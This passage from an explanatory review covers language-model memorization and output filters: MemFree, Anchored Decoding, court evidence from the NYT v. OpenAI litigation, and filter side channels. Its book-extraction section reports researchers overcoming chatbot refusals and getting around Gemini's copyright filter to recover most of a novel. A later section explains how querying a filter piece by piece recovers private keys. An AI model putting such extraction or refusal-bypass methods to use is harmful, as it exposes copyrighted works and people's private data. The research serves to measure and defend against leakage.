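With a smaller n, MemFree gave better protection, but the model lost some of its facts. The 63.0% is a win rate, which depends on what MemFree is compared with, so it does not mean that MemFree stopped 63% of the copying. In this case, MemFree was compared with other versions of itself and with no defence. In the main comparison, against a system prompt and a method that adds random noise, what appears to be the same version with n = 6 had a win rate of 45.7%.

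These figures also come from a test in which the model had the whole article in its prompt, so they measure copying from the input. To test memorized text, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the articles and gave it only the opening of each. MemFree's win rate in this test was 24.8%, barely above the 19.6% for no defence. The system prompt reached 54.1%, mainly because the model refused more often.

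MemFree shortened the runs of text copied exactly but did little against near-duplicates, whatever the value of n. The model tended to produce misspellings and extra spaces that let memorized text past the filter, as Ippolito and colleagues had found. No method did well when outputs were compared by similarity of meaning.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a similar shift with a different kind of defence, which steers the model's internal activity as it generates text. In an exploratory test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, weak steering cut the share of exact copies from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of inexact copies close to the source in meaning rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some exact copies probably became paraphrases, but the two shares together fell from 84% to 60%, so many outputs did move away from the source.

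### Passages that a model has almost memorized

A model can also produce near-copies because it never memorized the passage perfectly. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the last ten tokens of 7,000 passages from the Pile. For each token, they gave the model the correct text before it and checked whether the model's most probable next token was right.

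The model got all ten tokens right in 10.5% of the passages and missed only one or two in another 18.8%. An exact-match test counts the second group as safe, although the model reproduced most of the text.

Chen and Shokri label every passage with at least one wrong token as partly memorized, which covers 89.5% of all passages. That label is too broad, because a model can correctly guess many tokens of a passage it has never seen.

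The researchers could recover few of the almost-memorized passages. Their method, which needs access to the model's token probabilities, extracted about 9% of the endings with one wrong token and under 1% of those with two. Endings with one wrong token made up 8.2% of the passages, so the method adds roughly 0.7% of all passages to the 10.5% that the model recalls without it. The method also missed about an eighth of the endings that greedy decoding gets right.

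A successful extraction in this study reproduces the ending exactly, so a filter that lists those ten tokens would block it. The same filter would let through the model's ordinary output, which has one token wrong.

### When a variant carries the same content

Whether altered text still reveals the original content depends on the type of data. A reader still gets a newspaper article if the model changes one word in ten, but changing one digit of a phone number produces a different person's number. Changing only the number's format, from "555-0142" to "555 0142", still reveals it.

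Errors of this kind are likely in the data that matter most for privacy. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes research in which models made more mistakes when reproducing less predictable text, and passwords are among the least predictable text. A password with one wrong character doesn't open the account, but someone who suspects a single mistake has only a short list of alternatives to try. A seven-digit phone number with one wrong digit has 7 × 9 = 63 possible corrections.

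Rewording also affects copyright and privacy differently. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, whereas privacy concerns the facts themselves. A newspaper may have no claim left if a model thoroughly rewords its report, but a model that rewords a sentence about someone's epilepsy still discloses the epilepsy.

Rewording doesn't always solve the copyright problem. US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and a close paraphrase of a novel can meet that test. This is why Wei and colleagues used so many measures, and they warn that none can settle a legal case.

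The difference affects how to read the published tests. Wei and colleagues gave a method credit if the model could still answer questions about the blocked articles. Zhang and colleagues did the same for BloomScrub, which preserved almost all the facts. If the articles had been medical records, that result would have meant the filter protected almost nothing.

BloomScrub's remedy is itself a paraphrase, which suits a newspaper's complaint but would do nothing for a patient.

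### One medical sentence in five forms

Suppose the training set contains the invented sentence "Nora Whitlock of 14 Quarry Lane has had epilepsy since March 2019", and a model has memorized it. The table shows five ways the model might disclose it.

| Form | Output | Filters that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nora Whitlock of 14 Quarry Lane has had epilepsy since March 2019. | Exact, approximate or meaning-based matching; a detector |
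| Near-verbatim | Nora Whitlock of 14 Quarry Ln has had epilepsy since March 2019. | Approximate or meaning-based matching; a detector |
| Paraphrased | Ms Whitlock, who lives on Quarry Lane, developed epilepsy in the spring of 2019. | Meaning-based matching; a detector |
| Translated | Nora Whitlock, de Quarry Lane 14, padece epilepsia desde marzo de 2019. | Meaning-based matching that covers both languages; a detector that covers Spanish |
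| Encoded | The same sentence in a code that the reader can reverse | A filter that recognizes the code, or one that blocks text it can't read |

Exact matching fails if "Lane" becomes "Ln". This splits the 12-word original into matching runs of five and six words, so a filter that looks for ten matching words in a row finds nothing. BloomScrub would find one run, "has had epilepsy since March 2019", but it has only 28 characters without spaces, which is too short to act on if the limit is 50 characters.

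Rewording affects a detector less than any kind of matching, because a detector looks for names, addresses and diagnoses in whatever sentence they occur. If it masks the name and address in the paraphrase, the reader learns only that somebody developed epilepsy. The objection of Ippolito and colleagues is therefore much weaker against detectors than against matching filters. But detectors miss some personal information, particularly health data and partial names such as "Ms Whitlock". They would also have trouble with "the piano teacher on Quarry Lane has epilepsy", which names nobody but would identify the teacher to any neighbour.

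Memorized text is hardest to filter when it is encoded. A provider can block output that doesn't look like ordinary language, but this would also block output that programmers regularly ask for, such as file fingerprints and compressed data. Checking for known codes catches only those on the provider's list. An ordinary user is unlikely to receive encoded personal data, such as a diagnosis, by accident, so encoding matters mainly when someone deliberately tries to extract data.

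### Approximate matching

One reply to the objection is to make matching filters more tolerant of changed wording. Ippolito and colleagues themselves point to plagiarism detection, which has long dealt with reordered sentences and substituted words.

Levenshtein distance, a common measure of how much two texts differ, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Changing "Lane" to "Ln" takes two deletions. The original sentence is 65 characters long without its full stop, so a filter that allowed differences of up to 5% would match text with up to three edits and catch the near-verbatim form.

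Blocking near matches works well for long texts, because two independent writers seldom produce nearly the same paragraph, but it works badly for short strings. A filter that blocks 555-0142 and every number that differs from it by one digit blocks 63 other numbers. If the filter's list contained a million of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers, chosen at random, a given number would have about a 0.1% chance (0.9^64) of getting past the filter. A simple pattern that matches any phone number would block almost the same numbers without a list.

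Tolerant matching is also slower than MemFree's single lookup per token. A tolerant filter has to find the listed texts that might be similar to the output and compare them with it, or store many variants of each text.

Ippolito and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee every variant of a memorized text. They expect developers to keep revising filters as new variants get through, and they expect this to get harder as models improve, since a more capable model can restate a text in more ways. They also note that "too similar" means different things for code and prose, so one threshold won't suit both.

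### Matching by meaning

A meaning-based filter uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter then compares the output's list a with the list b of each protected text, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they don't. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* counts outputs above 0.8 as similar in meaning. A filter that compares text this way could catch the paraphrase about Nora Whitlock, and also the translation if the embedding model covers Spanish.

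Two texts can be similar in meaning without one being a copy of the other. Two newspapers' independent reports of the same election will score high for similarity, and so will two sentences about different people with epilepsy. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* warns that its measure can't distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity.

False alarms also become more common as the list of protected texts grows. Suppose the filter wrongly matches an output with an unrelated protected text only once in a million comparisons. With 1,000 texts on the list, it would raise a false alarm on about one answer in 1,000. With a million texts, which is far fewer than a large training set contains, it would raise one on about 63% of answers (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000), if the errors are independent.

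Meaning-based matching is therefore more realistic for a short list of particularly sensitive items than for a whole training set. A provider could also have a language model check whether each matched output discloses the listed fact about the listed person. That would remove many false alarms but add delay, and the provider would still have to know which facts to list.

### Staying close to a model that never read the text

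*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a "risky" model, which may have memorized protected text, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It mixes the two models' probabilities for each token, as Segal and colleagues' method does for fine-tuned models, and doesn't need a list of protected text. A model that has memorized a novel gives its next sentence a much higher probability than a model that wasn't trained on it, so mixing the two makes copying less likely.

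The system measures how far the mixture p departs from the safe model s by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖s) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/s(y))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y, and the result is 0 if the two agree completely. The user sets a budget for the whole answer. At each token, the program finds the mixture that is closest to the risky model r while staying within the available budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

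p(y) ∝ s(y)^(1−w) · r(y)^w

where w is between 0 and 1 and as large as the budget allows.

Suppose the next token is one of the ten digits. The risky model has memorized a phone number and assigns 91% probability to the correct digit and 1% to each of the others, while the safe model assigns 10% to every digit. Following the risky model completely would use 1.8 units of the budget. If only 0.1 units are available, the risky model's weight w is about 1/4, and the memorized digit gets a probability of about 26%.

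The system carries unused budget over from one token to later ones. This keeps the text fluent, because most tokens use little of it and a few need a lot. The system starts with less budget if the prompt itself looks memorized. The expected total provably never exceeds the user's limit.

The researchers tested Anchored Decoding on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels with six pairs of models. They scored each defence by how much of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model it closed, averaged over six measures of shared wording. They report that Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the gap while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual as the risky model's.

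They also used 75% as their threshold for high protection. Anchored Decoding reached it with all six model pairs, and MemFree with one, in which the risky model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. For that pair, at that threshold, 53% of the claims in the biographies were correct with Anchored Decoding, compared with 37% with MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MemFree, because the researchers gave it only one retrieved passage to check against instead of a full list.

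For the same pair, running the second model slowed generation only modestly, by a factor of about 1.1. The larger drawback is that the method may suppress rare facts the risky model has learned along with novels it has memorized, because it can't distinguish between the two. He and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as safe models improve.

The guarantee is also weaker than a block, because it only limits how far the system departs from the safe model on average. The system can still output a protected passage, such as a famous quotation that the safe model learned from a blog post. The method doesn't address text that a user puts into the prompt.

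The method is attractive for personal data because it doesn't depend on recognizing a paraphrase. A model that never read about Nora Whitlock's epilepsy should assign the fact a low probability in any wording. But He and colleagues only suggest privacy as a future use, and their main tests measured shared wording.

The budget can fail to protect short items. The smallest budget tested was 0.1 per token for answers of up to 200 tokens, or 20 in total. Copying a 50-token passage at 1.8 per token would use 90, far more than the budget allows. But if the two models made the same predictions for the first 120 tokens of an answer, the system would have 12 unused units, enough to follow the risky model through all seven digits of a phone number. It would then produce the right number with a probability of 0.91^7, or about 52%, without breaking the guarantee.

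To protect privacy as well, a developer would need a safe model trained on text without personal details, or one trained with differential privacy. An open licence permits copying but doesn't show that the people mentioned in a text agreed to appear there, and a public-domain court record can contain a diagnosis.

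## Whether deployed safeguards withstand deliberate extraction

Commercial chatbots rarely reproduce long passages of training text for ordinary users, but in 2025 researchers recovered most of a famous novel from three of the four systems they tested. Both findings concern complete systems that combine refusal training with filters and other measures, so they are better evidence of how well the safeguards work together than of what a filter adds.

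### What ordinary users received from ChatGPT

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which is now being litigated together with suits by four other groups of publishers. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that all three companies presented their arguments in September 2026, each hoping for a favourable ruling before a possible trial.

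During the case, OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and its expert searched them for the publishers' articles. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012% of the conversations. The publishers' experts put the rate at 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The longest copies were 29 and 43 words long.

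These rates don't all have the same denominator. The Intercept's 0.000002% would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have divided by something larger. The choice of denominator also affects the rate in a parallel lawsuit by book authors. OpenAI's second *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in that case reports 14 copies from the plaintiffs' 212 books in the same 20 million conversations, which contain 95 million outputs. OpenAI divides by conversations to get a rate of 0.00007%, but dividing by outputs would give 0.000015%. Twelve of the 14 copies had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

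The sample contained 24 instances, and the expected number for a sample of this size is probably between 15 and 36, so chance alone could not change the estimate much. But even a rate this low can produce many copies, because more than a billion people use OpenAI's models. If ChatGPT held a billion conversations in a day, a rate of 0.00012% would mean 1,200 copies of these publishers' articles.

The expert also searched only for works in the lawsuit. The trade publication PPC Land puts their number at more than 10.8 million, and the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training. The search did not cover other newspapers, song lyrics, code or any personal data. A copy of 43 words is a small part of an article, but it is long enough to contain someone's name, address and diagnosis. The court figures are good evidence that ChatGPT seldom copies news in ordinary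 use, but they don't measure how often it reveals private details.

### The dispute over the sample

The publishers don't accept the 20 million conversations as a fair sample. In July 2026 they asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), 17 media organizations made the request. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in the motion, originally wanted 120 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and that it replaced more than 1.7 million of those chosen for the sample because of deletions and a processing error. They also complain that OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the judge said made it unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions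 in January 2026.

These are one side's allegations. If the 1.7 million conversations that were replaced had contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest, the sample would have held about 43 instances instead of 24, and the rate would still have been only about 0.0002%. The earlier deletions are harder to dismiss, because nobody can check what was in those conversations. They included chats that users had deleted or held in a temporary mode, and people who use a chatbot to copy articles might well prefer to leave no record.

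The publishers also allege that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched an article from the web. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that text copied from a fetched article looks identical to text regurgitated from training data. A shortage of web-fetch conversations would make the sample understate how much ChatGPT copies news overall, but it should matter much less for measuring training data leakage.

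OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that the publishers' expert had predicted relevant material in 0.001% to 0.006% of the outputs, or between 200 and 1,200 of 20 million conversations. The 24 verbatim copies found are fewer than that, but they don't refute the prediction, because "relevant" covers more than verbatim copying.

OpenAI repeated its expert's figure in a brief of 23 October 2026. According to PayAuthors' summary of that brief, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the court had not yet ruled.

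### Deliberate tests in the same litigation

Both sides also tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce the articles. OpenAI's expert first submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. If something never happens in n independent tries, its true rate is probably below 3/n, or about 0.004% here. That limit is more than 30 times the rate in the real conversations, so the study was too small to detect copying that rare.

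He then used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets. On average, ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of an article. An average over so few articles can conceal large differences between them. It would also be 2.3% if ChatGPT had reproduced 44% of one article and nothing of the other 18.

Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent more than 250 million prompts, partly to models that OpenAI has never released and through the developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works.

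OpenAI presents these results as proof that extraction fails even under extreme effort. That is fair for a typical article, since 4.4% of 1,000 words is a sentence or two. But the Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of them would be about 157,000. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* makes a similar distinction when it holds that some leading commercial models have memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted text in absolute terms, though not relative to their training data.

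The test is also a poor guide to ChatGPT's safeguards, and is better evidence about the model's weights. An unreleased model may lack the finished product's protections, which would make extraction easier than it is for the public.

In the authors' case, an expert for the plaintiffs sent more than 5.3 million prompts. The longest unbroken copy he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the novel. That is several printed pages, and far more than the 122 words in the longest copy that turned up in ordinary use, though OpenAI stresses the small percentage. The total recovered from a book could be larger, because the figure covers only the longest single passage.

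### Thirteen books and four commercial systems

For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. Most were books that an open Llama model was already known to have memorized heavily.

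Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with plain requests for the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Its cost figures exclude the cost of overcoming refusals, which was low.

| System | Refused at first | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost |
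|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and of *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. Most of the other attempts on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. None of the four systems produced the romance novel *The Duchess War*.

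A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the system refused to continue. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the novel is so long that this came to about 3,700 words.

### How the researchers measured the recovered text

The researchers counted only long passages that were nearly identical to the book. A program found every run of words that the output and the book had in common, in the same order. It joined runs separated by no more than two differing words and dropped anything still shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and dropped anything shorter than 100. The recovered share is

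matched words in the remaining passages / words in the whole book

For example, suppose the output matches the book for 60 words, changes one word, matches for 30 more, changes six and matches for another 25. The program first joins the 60 and the 30 into a passage of 90 matched words. In the second round it adds the 25, which gives 115. That is over the limit, so the 115 matched words count, but the seven changed words do not. If the output had not matched the book again after the first 90 matched words, none of them would have counted.

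This measure is strict enough that the copies of 29 and 43 words from the New York Times case would both score zero. It also leaves out passages that come out in the wrong order and counts a repeated passage only once, so it probably understates how much memorized text the systems produced.

The measure also excludes text that only follows a book's plot and uses its characters. GPT-4.1 wrote pages of such text for *A Game of Thrones* and scored zero for that novel. A court might still treat this text as too similar to the original.

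The book study also included a small version of the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues call for. The researchers tried the same procedure on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had collected the training data for all four models, and none of the models could continue it. One novel is a small control group, but memorization is the only plausible explanation for the main results, in which models reproduced thousands of words of a book.

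### Why the two bodies of evidence differ so much

The lawsuits seem to show that extraction hardly works, while the book study recovered a whole novel. Most of this difference comes from the choice of texts. The researchers picked famous books that they expected models to have memorized, whereas the publishers' experts worked with a vast archive of articles, most of which probably appear on few web pages. The average extraction rate over millions of ordinary articles will be low even if a model has memorized a few of them.

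The systems also differed. The lawsuits concern OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and in the book study OpenAI's system again leaked the least. However, the researchers warn against ranking the four systems, because they used different settings for each and reported the best single run. Another procedure might have produced a different order.

GPT-4.1's 4.0% also reflects where the system stopped, and the model may have memorized much more. The researchers recovered more text in a more intensive attempt. Similarly, the book study extracted none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 in a single run, while the authors' expert extracted 1,899 words from OpenAI's earlier models with millions of prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but a failed attempt is clearly weak evidence that a text is safe from extraction.

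None of these figures carries over directly to private records. Famous books are all over the internet, in pirated copies, quotations and reviews. A model is much less likely to have memorised a medical record that leaked onto one web page well enough to reproduce it, which makes the record harder to extract. But the record is also much less likely to be on a filter's list, so if the model can reproduce it, a matching filter is less likely to block it.

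### Separating the filter from everything else

OpenAI attributes ChatGPT's low rate of copying to deduplication, training choices that discourage memorization, refusal training and an output filter. It calls these measures highly effective "separately and taken together", but it gives rates only for the combination.

The filter is a Bloom filter that checks answers as the model generates them. OpenAI says that comparing every answer with all of its training data, which runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words, would be infeasible. A Bloom filter with a 1% error rate needs 9.6 bits per item, so a list of ten trillion different n-grams would take up about 12 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary server. OpenAI instead listed passages that its models were prone to regurgitate in internal tests. This is a sensible use of limited space, since the models would never reproduce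 most of their training text. But the filter then protects only the passages that OpenAI found in its own tests, and someone who finds a new way to make the model recite training text may well extract a passage that isn't on the list.

Logs of ordinary use aren't enough to measure how much such a filter blocks, because they contain only what users received. The 24 instances in the logs could be all that the model produced, or what remained of 2,400 after the filter caught 99% of copied passages. The rate also depends on what users request. OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old news articles, and if users seldom ask for them, the rate would be low even without safeguards.

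Comparing conversations from before and after OpenAI introduced the filter would help. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter was introduced. The book authors' side found 31 copied passages in 108 million conversations, a total that matches the 88 million plus the 20 million. If the review did include the older logs, they contained at most 31 copies, a rate of about 0.000035%, which is half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million.

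The comparison is weak evidence that the filter had almost nothing to block in ordinary use, at least for these books. The two sides may have counted copies differently, the older conversations involved earlier models, and the 20 million conversations may also include some from before the filter was introduced. OpenAI could settle the question by running the same prompts with the filter on and off, or by publishing how many answers the filter blocks.

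In the book study too, an outsider can't easily tell whether a filter intervened or the model refused, except with Gemini. In early runs, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, which showed that its filter was active. The researchers found a way around the filter, and the final runs recovered three quarters of the book.

These results count against the filters that companies had in place in 2025 more than against filtering as a method. Long, nearly exact passages from one of the best-known novels are the easiest case for a matching filter. Checking every answer against the text of the book and withholding any that contained a long quote would have stopped most of this copying. Either the providers had no such filter on the interface the researchers used, or the book was not on its list, or small differences in wording let the text through,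 as they have with filters for exact copies.

### What the cost of extraction measures

The researchers paid about $120 to extract a nearly complete *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They quote an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". A cost that high does protect a novel that is still on sale, because hardly anyone will pay more for a flawed copy than for the original.

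The cost of extraction depends more on the provider's prices than on the safeguards. *Harry Potter* has roughly 80,000 words, so extracting its text cost about $1.60 per thousand recovered words from Claude and about $0.04 from Gemini. The researchers attributed Claude's higher cost to Anthropic's prices for long conversations.

An attacker also pays for failed attempts. The Claude run on *A Game of Thrones* cost $124.49, more than the one on *Harry Potter*, but its longest near-verbatim passage had only 1,091 words. If Claude runs on all eleven in-copyright books had cost $120 each, the total would have been $1,320, or $660 for each of the two books extracted almost completely. An attacker who already knows which books a model has memorized avoids most of this expense.

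For private data, cost per real record is a better measure than cost per book. A phone number or a diagnosis fits in one short answer, which costs a fraction of a cent, and unlike a book it can't be bought in a shop for less. The expense comes from finding out whose data the model has memorized. If the model has memorized data about one person in 10,000 and each query costs a tenth of a cent, an attacker who asks about everyone on a long list would pay about $10 for each real record, and would still have to separate the real records from those the model made up. An attacker interested in a single person would pay almost nothing but would usually fail.

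The number of requests may be a better basis for defence than their price. The publishers' experts needed more than 250 million prompts, and a provider should notice an outsider who sends that many. The *Harry Potter* runs took far fewer. Extraction took about 50 requests for Grok 3 and 170 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a busy programmer might send in a day. Including attempts to overcome refusals, it took about 740 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 5,200 for GPT-4.1. A cap strict enough to stop the shorter runs would also block ordinary customers. A provider would have to look at what the answers contain, for instance by checking whether successive answers together form a long copy of one book, which a filter that examines each answer separately can't detect.

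### How developers responded, and newer models

The researchers informed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. All except xAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, but companies routinely retire old models, so this may have had nothing to do with the study. At the end of the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

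Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of their successors, so the old percentages can't be read as current leakage rates. The keys that Zhao and colleagues obtained from deployed models in 2026 suggest the problem persists. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training made GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models recall far more text from copyrighted books.

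Fine-tuning is a particularly useful test of an output filter because it changes the model but not a filter that runs as a separate program. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, the provider can still check every answer before the customer receives it. Researchers used this method to recover pieces of New York Times articles from an OpenAI model, and whatever filter OpenAI had in place did not stop them.

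## Whether a filter can reveal what was in the training set

A matching filter can leak training data even when it works as intended. Its decisions depend on the training set, so anyone who observes them learns something about that set. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) call such a leak a side channel because it comes from a component around the model rather than the model itself. The simplest use of this side channel is membership inference.

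### What a block gives away

Suppose a perfect filter blocks every passage from the training set, and someone wants to know whether that set contains the invented sentence "Nora Whitlock of 14 Quarry Lane has had epilepsy since March 2019". If the system outputs it, the sentence was not in the training set, because the filter would have blocked it. If the system writes "Nora Whitlock of 14 Quarry Lane has had" and then continues with an odd word where "epilepsy" was by far the most likely, the filter probably blocked "epilepsy", which reveals the diagnosis to the reader.

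The second inference is less certain than the first, since a model can also fail to write a sentence for reasons unrelated to the filter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 guessed sentences were in the training set, and the filter suppresses all 100. If the model also fails to write 5% of the other 9,900, another 495 sentences are missing, and only 17% of the missing sentences come from the training set. If the model fails to write just 0.1% of the other 9,900, the figure is 91%.

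A system removes much of this doubt if it displays a notice when the filter acts, as Google's does, or lets users switch the filter off and see what changes, as Copilot does.

An attacker can also use a complete filter to confirm that the training set contained passages that nobody could extract from the model. A model usually memorizes only a small share of its training sequences, whereas a complete filter lists every n-gram in them.

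How much harm this does depends on the training set. Revealing that a model trained on a particular news article does little harm. But if a clinic trains a model on its patients' letters, confirming that a letter was in the set confirms that the person was a patient. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats membership inference and the output of memorized text as separate problems, and points out that limiting the first does not by itself prevent the second. A matching filter has the opposite weakness, since it stops the model from repeating a text but helps outsiders find out that the text was in the training set.

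### Dating Copilot's training data

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the idea on GitHub Copilot. They used tqdm, a popular and frequently updated programming library, and sampled changes with known dates whose code was still in the latest version. They then tested whether Copilot could produce the code from each change with its filter on. The filter let through some of the older code, which a perfect filter would have blocked, but it let through all of the code written after October 2021. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff.

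The test showed that the side channel works on a commercial product whose inner workings the researchers didn't know. It revealed nothing private, because the code was public and many developers publish their cutoff dates.

Today the same test would probably reveal the date of the last refresh of the filter's index instead, because GitHub now refreshes the index separately from any model's training.

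### A thousand keys that the model never learned

In a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues built a Bloom filter containing every run of 20 tokens in the training data of the GPT-Neo models. They then added 1,000 private keys of a kind people use to log in to remote computers. The keys were only in the filter, so the models could not have memorized them. The simulated attacker could send queries and see the filtered answers, and knew only the standard header at the start of every such key file.

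| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The size of the model made almost no difference, as one would expect if the keys came from the filter.

Each key was 512 characters long, so nobody could guess a whole key at once. The attack succeeded because a filter that lists short runs lets an attacker check a text piece by piece. Guessing the seven digits of 555-0142 all at once can take up to ten million attempts. If the attacker can check each digit separately, it takes at most 70, because the attempts for each digit add up instead of multiplying.

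The simulation favoured the attacker, who could make unlimited queries against a filter that listed everything in the training set, including text that occurred only once. Known filters are less complete, and neither Ippolito and colleagues' list of repeated n-grams nor OpenAI's list of regurgitated passages is likely to contain a key that one person published once. Debenedetti and colleagues knew of no widely used filter except Copilot's that matched a whole training set, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with keys on a commercial system since.

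Even so, the result weakens the case for improving filters by listing more of the training set. A longer list blocks more copies, but it also lets outsiders confirm more of the training data.

### Why the filter breaks a differential privacy guarantee

This side channel remains even when the model is trained with differential privacy (DP). The noise that DP requires is proportional to a computation's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change its output. DP-SGD limits the sensitivity of each training step by clipping each record's gradient. A matching filter has no such limit, because adding a single record to the training set can make a likely output impossible.

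Suppose that without Nora Whitlock's record the system would write the sentence about her in 1% of its answers to some question. With the record in the training set, the filter blocks the sentence every time. The DP inequality has to hold in both directions, so it requires

0.01 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

The first term on the right is zero for any ε, so the inequality holds only if δ is at least 0.01. For comparison, VaultGemma's δ is about 10^−10. This is why Debenedetti and colleagues describe the filter's sensitivity as unbounded.

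The post-processing property doesn't cover this filter, because the filter uses the private data. The model's own privacy guarantee still holds against someone who has the weights but no access to the filter. It doesn't hold for the model and filter combined, which is the system customers use.

### Deduplication before private training

Deduplication can cause the same kind of failure, although developers use it to protect privacy. Whether it deletes a record depends on which other records are in the collection, so adding one record can cause many others to be deleted. DP-SGD's guarantee covers a change of one record in the data left after deduplication.

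Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They chose one picture as the target and planted 256 near-duplicates, each similar enough to count as a duplicate of the target but not of the other planted pictures. The deduplication program removed all the planted pictures as copies if the target was present, and kept them all if it was absent. Two collections that had differed in one picture therefore differed in 256 after deduplication.

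The researchers used DP-SGD to train 128 models, with and without the target, and measured how well an attacker could tell the two kinds apart. Under DP, the share of members that an attack recognizes is at most e^ε times the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, plus δ. If an attack recognizes 90% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, e^ε must be at least about 900, so ε is at least 6.8.

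| ε according to the analysis of DP-SGD alone | ε of the whole system, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

At ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by 2.7. At 7.5, the factor is about 1,800. (Counting successes over 128 models could not establish values this high directly, so they presumably also rest on a statistical model of the attack's errors.)

The researchers deliberately built this worst case. It used images and needed someone who could plant hundreds of carefully made near-duplicates before training. Debenedetti and colleagues explain how the same dependence arises when a developer deletes repeated passages of text, where it could reveal one unknown word, such as a medical condition, in an otherwise known form. They report no experiment on the text version.

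They still recommend deduplication, because the leakage from repeated data is worse. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) also recommends it for models trained with DP, whose guarantee is weaker for repeated text. That seems right for a developer whose data nobody has tampered with, but it is a mistake to quote DP-SGD's ε as if it also covered the deduplication.

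### Detectors that never consult the training set

A filter that doesn't use the training set can't reveal what is in it. For example, a filter that matches the format of phone numbers masks memorized and invented numbers alike, so the masking doesn't show whether a number was in the training data.

A detector can also help keep a matching filter from revealing what is on its list. If the detector masks everything that looks like a private key before the matching filter acts, listed and unlisted keys produce the same output, at least where the detector recognizes them.

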